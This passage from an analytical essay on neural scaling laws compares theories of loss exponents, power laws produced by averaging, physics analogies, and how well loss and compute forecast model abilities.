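| Model family | Quantity | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | training time | 0.333 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
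| Chinchilla | depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Chinchilla | data | 0.333 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | model size | 0.333 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | data | 0.333 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

The data exponents are close to the prediction. The width exponent for Chinchilla is about two standard errors too low, and the size exponent for Farseer is about three standard errors too low. Liu and Gore also left out runs they considered undertrained, including 80 of Farseer's 404. Leaving them out is consistent with a formula meant for large, well-trained models, but it gives Liu and Gore some freedom to choose which runs they test the theory on.

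Compute is a harder test of the theory, which predicts an exponent of 1/6, or 0.167. Besiroglu's constants imply 0.178, but the fitted exponent is 0.111 for Chen's standard transformers and 0.093 for Gundlach's modern ones. Gundlach's models may be too small for the theory to apply, but Chen's used amounts of compute that overlap with Hoffmann's. Part of the difference could come from the estimated floors, yet the exponents of ordinary transformers still vary by a factor of nearly two between studies. This variation is a larger problem for the claim that exponents are fixed than the 4% to 5% difference between Chen's designs.

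### Exponents from the statistics of language

A rival theory holds that the data determine the exponent. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from two measurements of a text collection. The correlation between tokens n places apart weakens roughly as n^(−r). The gap between the uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, and its limit shrinks as n^(−h).

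In a training set of P tokens, random noise in the correlations is about P^(−1/2). A model can detect only correlations stronger than this noise, which extend to a distance of about P^(1/(2r)) tokens. More data therefore lets the model use more distant context. If it learns quickly to use everything within that distance, most of the remaining error comes from context beyond it, and the reducible loss falls as P^(−h/(2r)).

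For TinyStories, a collection of AI-written short stories, h is 0.325 and r is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. The predicted exponent for a collection of Wikipedia articles is 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained small transformers on both collections and found slopes that agreed with the predictions over most of the range, without adjusting any constants. The usable context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, so the theory has not been tested at the scale of commercial models.

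Their idea of a universality class also differs from Liu and Gore's. Architectures in the same class would share an exponent on any given data set, but the exponent would change with the data. They expect many deep networks to belong to one such class and shallow networks to fall outside it.

### Power laws without power-law data

Many theories trace the power law in the loss to power laws in the data, such as Zipf's law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* provides a counterexample by training two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 random links. Each step of a walk is equally likely to go to any neighbouring point. Neither the links nor the walks contain a power law, but the reducible loss still followed one, with an exponent of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. With 1,000 points and 5,000 links, the exponents were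 about 0.67 and 0.68.

The study then made the data gradually more like language. The exponent for model size was 0.98 when each token depended only on the one before it. It fell to 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer and to 0.50 for text from a two-layer one. The exponent for data changed less, from 0.55 to 0.46.

These results show that a power law in the loss does not require one in the data. They do not refute Cagnetta's account of natural language, since different causes can produce power laws in different settings, but they count against any claim that one set of exponents applies to all data. Liu and Gore cite the study in support of their view that power laws can arise from general mechanisms, although its exponents differ from theirs. They could reply that their exponent of 1/3 applies only when the next token is fairly predictable, which is not the case in the larger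 random network, where a walk has about 13 equally likely next steps on average.

### Can both theories be right?

Cagnetta and colleagues predict a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19, while Liu and Gore predict 0.33. Liu and Gore suggest that the two theories describe different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens and the exponent depends on the data. Later, they sharpen and the 1/3 law applies. If so, the slope for a single model should steepen during training, which researchers can check.

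However, the two theories hold different things fixed. Cagnetta's experiments limit the amount of text while using a large enough model and enough compute. Liu and Gore consider training that uses new text at each step, and argue that the number of steps is the limiting factor. Training for longer on the same text could distinguish the two theories. If the number of steps is the limiting factor, the loss should keep falling, at least while the text is varied enough.

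How the floor is handled may also explain some of the gap. Cagnetta's comparison of curves rescales the total loss without subtracting a floor, and leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent in the Pythia example.

Chen's results count against fixed exponents, but only moderately. In Liu and Gore's formula, better coefficients give a constant compute multiplier once models are large, so a multiplier that kept growing would contradict it. One of Chen's findings does fit the formula. Sharing weights across the repeated middle parts increased the compute needed by a nearly constant factor, and Liu and Gore had predicted that such "looped" transformers would change only the coefficients. But they add the condition that the underlying mechanisms stay the same. The boundary operator changes how much the deeper layers contribute, so a defender could say that it alters the depth mechanism and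 creates a new class. Unless researchers can measure the mechanism separately, defenders could explain away almost any contrary result this way.

### What physics has that machine learning lacks

Physicists can usually tell which class a system belongs to before they measure its exponents, mainly from the number of spatial dimensions and the symmetry of the quantity that changes at the transition, such as magnetisation. Machine learning has no agreed list of such properties. Liu and Gore propose softmax and predictable targets, while Cagnetta proposes fast learning within the usable context. The rule for setting initial weights and learning rates may also matter. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports an exponent for model size of about 0.50 with one rule and 0.35 with another, though the runs also differed in other settings. It adds that perfect tuning at each size might remove the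 power law in model size.

Physics also has relations between exponents that experiments can test. Near a magnet's critical temperature, three exponents describe its heat capacity, its magnetisation and its response to a weak magnetic field. The first plus twice the second plus the third equals 2, and experimenters can measure each one separately. The relation that gives the compute exponent of 1/6 is weaker, because it follows from minimising an equation that already contains the other exponents. Cagnetta's formula is closer to the physics relations because it links the loss to properties of text. But the team measured only the correlations directly, by counting tokens, and estimated h from the losses of trained models.

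The renormalization group explains universality in physics, and Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) try to build a version for learning in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*. They begin with an infinitely wide network, whose outputs follow a Gaussian process, a bell curve extended to whole functions. They break the function it learns into patterns, ordered by how much data each takes to learn. Then they remove the patterns the available data cannot determine and rescale the rest, much as a physicist removes fine detail from a description of a magnet.

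The analogy holds only in part. Peraza Coppola and colleagues note that data and models have no agreed notion of scale comparable to distance in a magnet. In their theory, a disturbance to the simple network grows under rescaling with a range of exponents, rather than the single exponent it would have in physics. They do find a form of universality, in that with enough data, networks that differ in these disturbances behave increasingly like the simple one. But the theory assumes that the data has a power-law structure and that networks depart only slightly from the infinitely wide case. The result does not give all networks the same exponents, because the power-law exponent still depends on the data and the architecture. The theory also does not yet cover the language models whose scaling laws are in dispute.

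Curve collapse is a more direct test. Physicists rescale the axes of measurements from different materials, and if the materials share a class, the points fall on one curve. Cagnetta and colleagues did this for the loss at different context lengths n. The curves came together when they divided the amount of data by n^(2r) and multiplied the loss by n^h, and the match generally got worse when they moved r or h outside the estimated range. One exception was a LLaMA-style model, whose curves matched better with r between 0.6 and 0.7 than with the measured 0.88. Liu and Gore subtracted a separately fitted final loss from the training curve of each of eight Pythia models and found that these curves also coincide. Both studies compared closely related models trained on the same text, whereas the collapses that persuaded physicists were across different substances.

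## Is "law" the right word for these regularities?

Calling a fitted curve a law can suggest that someone knows why it holds, that it extends beyond the range tested, or that it predicts what AI will be able to do. Prominent developers have rejected at least the strongest reading of the word. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls the term "a misnomer" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (November 2024). He describes scaling laws as "empirical regularities" and "not laws of the universe", though he would bet on them continuing. In a keynote speech the same month, Satya Nadella (2024), the chief executive of Microsoft, said they were "not physical laws" but "just empirical observations".

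Both men compared them to Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more powerful computer chips. The comparison is apt about certainty, but it is misleading because Moore's law describes what an industry achieved over several decades, which nobody can rerun. A neural scaling law relates quantities that researchers set and measure, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the experiment. Nadella blurred this difference by citing a doubling of AI performance every six months, which is a trend over time and not a relation between loss and compute.

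### How averaging can produce a power law

Stumpf and Porter wanted a mechanism that explains a power law before anyone drew conclusions from it. Averaging is one possible mechanism, and it can produce a power law from parts that don't individually follow one.

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try. The chance that it has still failed after k tries is (1−p)^k, which falls exponentially. Now take many problems, with p spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is

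∫₀¹ (1−p)^k dp = 1/(k+1)

For large k this is almost exactly k^(−1), a power law with an exponent of 1.

| Tries k | Failure rate at p = 0.1 | At p = 0.01 | At p = 0.001 | Average over all p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.387 | 0.914 | 0.991 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 0.00003 | 0.370 | 0.906 | 0.01 |
| 999 | almost 0 | 0.00004 | 0.368 | 0.001 |

After 99 tries, the model has almost certainly solved any problem with p = 0.1. Most of the remaining failures come from problems with p around 0.01 or less, which make up about one problem in a hundred. After 999 tries, most come from roughly the hardest one in a thousand. The average failure rate falls slowly because there are always some harder problems left.

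Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in records of Pythia language models making repeated attempts at 128 problems from MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. They measured the negative logarithm of the success rate, which nearly equals the failure rate when failures are rare. With more attempts, it fell exponentially on each problem but as a power law for the average across problems.

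They also proved that, under mild assumptions, the average falls as k^(−b) only if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). An even spread gives b = 1. A test with more very hard problems has a smaller b, so the average falls more slowly. If every problem has at least some minimum chance of success, the average eventually falls exponentially too.

Schaeffer and colleagues used this mechanism to estimate the exponent from the spread of single-try success rates. On artificial data, their relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a line. But the mechanism also makes the exponent look less like a law of AI, because the exponent depends on which problems are in the test. It also doesn't explain why the problems' difficulties are spread as they are.

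The result is about repeated attempts by a trained model, not about loss falling as models grow. But loss is also an average over many tokens, so something similar could happen in training. Amodei, a former biophysicist, offers a version of this idea on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He suggests that language has a few very common patterns and a long tail of rarer ones, and that a larger network captures more of the tail, so a smooth tail would produce smooth improvement. He calls this "pure speculation", and it cannot explain every case, since *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found power laws in the loss for data without such a tail.

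### Kepler, Boyle and Hooke

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, admit that "we still do not know" why loss follows a power law. They don't think this disqualifies it as a law, since Kepler's, Boyle's and Hooke's laws all began as regularities in data and the explanations came later. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, also allows that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism.

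This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a law must come with a mechanism. It is a weaker reason to expect neural scaling laws to turn out like the famous ones, because in all three historical cases the exponent stays the same from one system to the next and only the coefficients change. Kepler found that the time any planet takes to orbit the sun grows as the 3/2 power of its average distance. In Boyle's law, the pressure of any gas at constant temperature varies as the −1 power of its volume. Springs differ in stiffness, but each one stretches in proportion to the load, within its limits.

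Neural scaling laws share a general form, but their exponents vary. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) cites early results in which the exponent ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 across tasks such as vision and language. The historical list also contains only successes. Kleiber's law of metabolism began the same way, but later data undermined its single exponent. Simon and colleagues themselves warn that most large-scale statistics of neural networks obey no simple law, or don't appear to until someone plots them against the right quantity.

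### What Hooke's law implies about range

Hooke's law holds only up to a certain load. Under a small force, a material stretches in proportion to the force and its internal structure stays the same, as Simon and colleagues note in another context. A larger force changes the structure, and the stretch is no longer proportional. Hooke's law is still called a law, so a neural scaling law could also deserve the name even if it holds only within limits.

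An engineer can load a sample of steel until it yields, note the limit, and design a bridge that stays well below it. An AI developer instead uses a scaling law to forecast the loss of a model larger than any yet trained, which means deliberately working outside the tested range. Curves that fit the existing training runs equally well can give very different forecasts outside that range. Simon and colleagues want a mature theory to include its limits of validity, as theories in physics do, but nobody has established an upper limit for neural scaling laws.

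More is known about the lower end. Researchers had found scaling laws unreliable for small models, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, blame poor tuning. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. They also varied how many combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) they tried at each size:

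- With 4 combinations, there was no visible law.
- With 16, the points were too noisy for a reliable fit.
- With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly.
- With 256, it was accurate.

Small models need this much searching because few combinations of settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

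The law describes the best loss a developer can reach at each size, not the loss any given training run will reach. That is a reasonable idealisation, but it makes the law harder to refute. If the loss of a very large model stopped falling, a defender could say the developer had chosen the wrong settings. Sometimes the defender would be right. Amodei recalls cases in which progress seemed to level off because of numerical instability and resumed after a fix. A fair test would therefore need to specify the amount of tuning in advance.

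### Does lower loss mean more ability?

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate two claims that are often both called the scaling hypothesis. The weak version holds that loss falls as a power law in training compute. They consider this falsifiable but "uninteresting" by itself, because people care about loss mainly as a sign of ability. The strong version holds that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They argue that this is unfalsifiable in its current form, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when, and so is compatible with whatever a larger model can or cannot do.

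Their verdict on the strong version seems right, but the weak version is harder to falsify than they suggest. They would count it as refuted if loss stopped falling with more compute. But loss also levels off in Hoffmann's equation, and an analyst can raise the estimated floor after seeing the result. The weak version is properly testable only if someone fixes the constants and the margin of error beforehand.

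Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also doubt that existing tests measure AI abilities well. Human scores on different reasoning tests correlate, which is some evidence that the tests measure a common faculty, but nobody has shown that they measure the same thing in a language model. Results can also depend on the scoring method. They cite work in which apparent jumps in arithmetic ability disappeared when researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers.

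Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often loss predicts performance on downstream tasks, which test things people want a model to do, such as answering questions. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and checked whether performance on each roughly followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. It did for 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend.

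Small changes in the set-up could alter the result. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations of a text, models trained on two collections of web text followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on one of those collections. When they measured loss on computer code instead, one group appeared much better. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the same switch reversed which group looked better. The trend for CommonsenseQA went up and down in one study but was clean in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

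The 39% figure comes from one group of tasks and models, so it is not a general success rate for AI forecasts. Some irregular results may also reflect a narrow range of losses. For example, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a study whose models had similar losses, but showed one in another study with a wider spread. The authors limit their conclusion to current practice and think better methods might help.

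The strongest reply comes from researchers at Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped loss altogether and predicted accuracy from training compute C:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero. If −log Q falls from 1 to 0.5, accuracy rises from 37% to 61%, and another halving takes it to 78%. The team ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to the smaller training runs, then used it to predict how accurate models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute would be on 12 benchmarks. The average error was two percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems.

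This shows that accuracy can be predictable, but the conditions were favourable because the models shared a training recipe and a fixed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The fits also left out runs that scored less than five percentage points above random guessing, so they do not show whether an ability can be predicted before it first appears. They also do not establish that a power law is the best description, since a more flexible curve with a bend in it predicted better on six of the 12 benchmarks.

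A forecast may not need a simple formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's accuracy on 66 tasks from its earlier results and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. Even when developers can't predict what abilities a given loss will bring, loss can still help them compare models. The 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues cites evidence that models with the same training data and the same loss have about the same abilities, even if their sizes and architectures differ.

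A benchmark score can be perfectly predictable and still not measure what people value. Diaz and Madaio (2024) argue in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* that this problem grows with scale. As AI affects more communities, some will want things that the metric ignores or that conflict with what others want. The average can then improve while the model gets worse for some groups. This is a good objection to reading a fitted loss curve as evidence that models are getting better for everyone, though it doesn't make the curve wrong. Researchers could test the objection by plotting separate curves for measures that different groups choose.

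### Marcus's objection and the progress since

In November 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that scaling laws were "empirical generalizations, not physical laws" and would eventually run out. He reported that the newest large models, not yet public, were less powerful than the laws had predicted. He argued that "scaling" had once meant forecasting performance from a model's size, data and compute, but had come to mean only hoping for some improvement. He was also sceptical of the newer method of giving a model more computing time for each answer, which he expected to work best in closed domains such as mathematics.

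Marcus and Amodei said almost the same thing about the word "law" that month, but they disagreed about whether to bet on the trend continuing. Marcus was fair to criticize Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whom he quotes as comparing the discovery of scaling to "a new square in the periodic table".

AI has advanced a great deal since then, and Marcus's pessimism about progress now looks wrong. In late 2024, Amodei put the best score on SWE-bench, a test of real programming tasks, at about 50%. In early 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that AI wrote 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic and that models were beginning to do PhD-level and professional work.

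However, this progress neither confirms nor refutes a particular loss curve, because much of it came from changes that the curve leaves out. Hoffmann's equation covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, increasingly with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this later training can substantially change task performance with no change in pre-training compute. A model can therefore get much better at programming even if pre-training scaling has stalled. Pre-training loss could also follow the predicted curve exactly while users notice little difference.

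Amodei says that the pre-training laws "have continued going" and that reinforcement learning shows similar scaling. For example, he says that scores on mathematics contests rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time. That relation differs from a power law in the loss, and it cannot continue forever, because scores cannot exceed 100%. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that reinforcement learning had no publicly known scaling law comparable to the one for loss.

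To test a loss curve at the largest scale, a developer would have to publish a predicted loss with a margin of error, train the model with the same recipe and kind of data, and report the result. Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison with their grown model, but at a much smaller scale.
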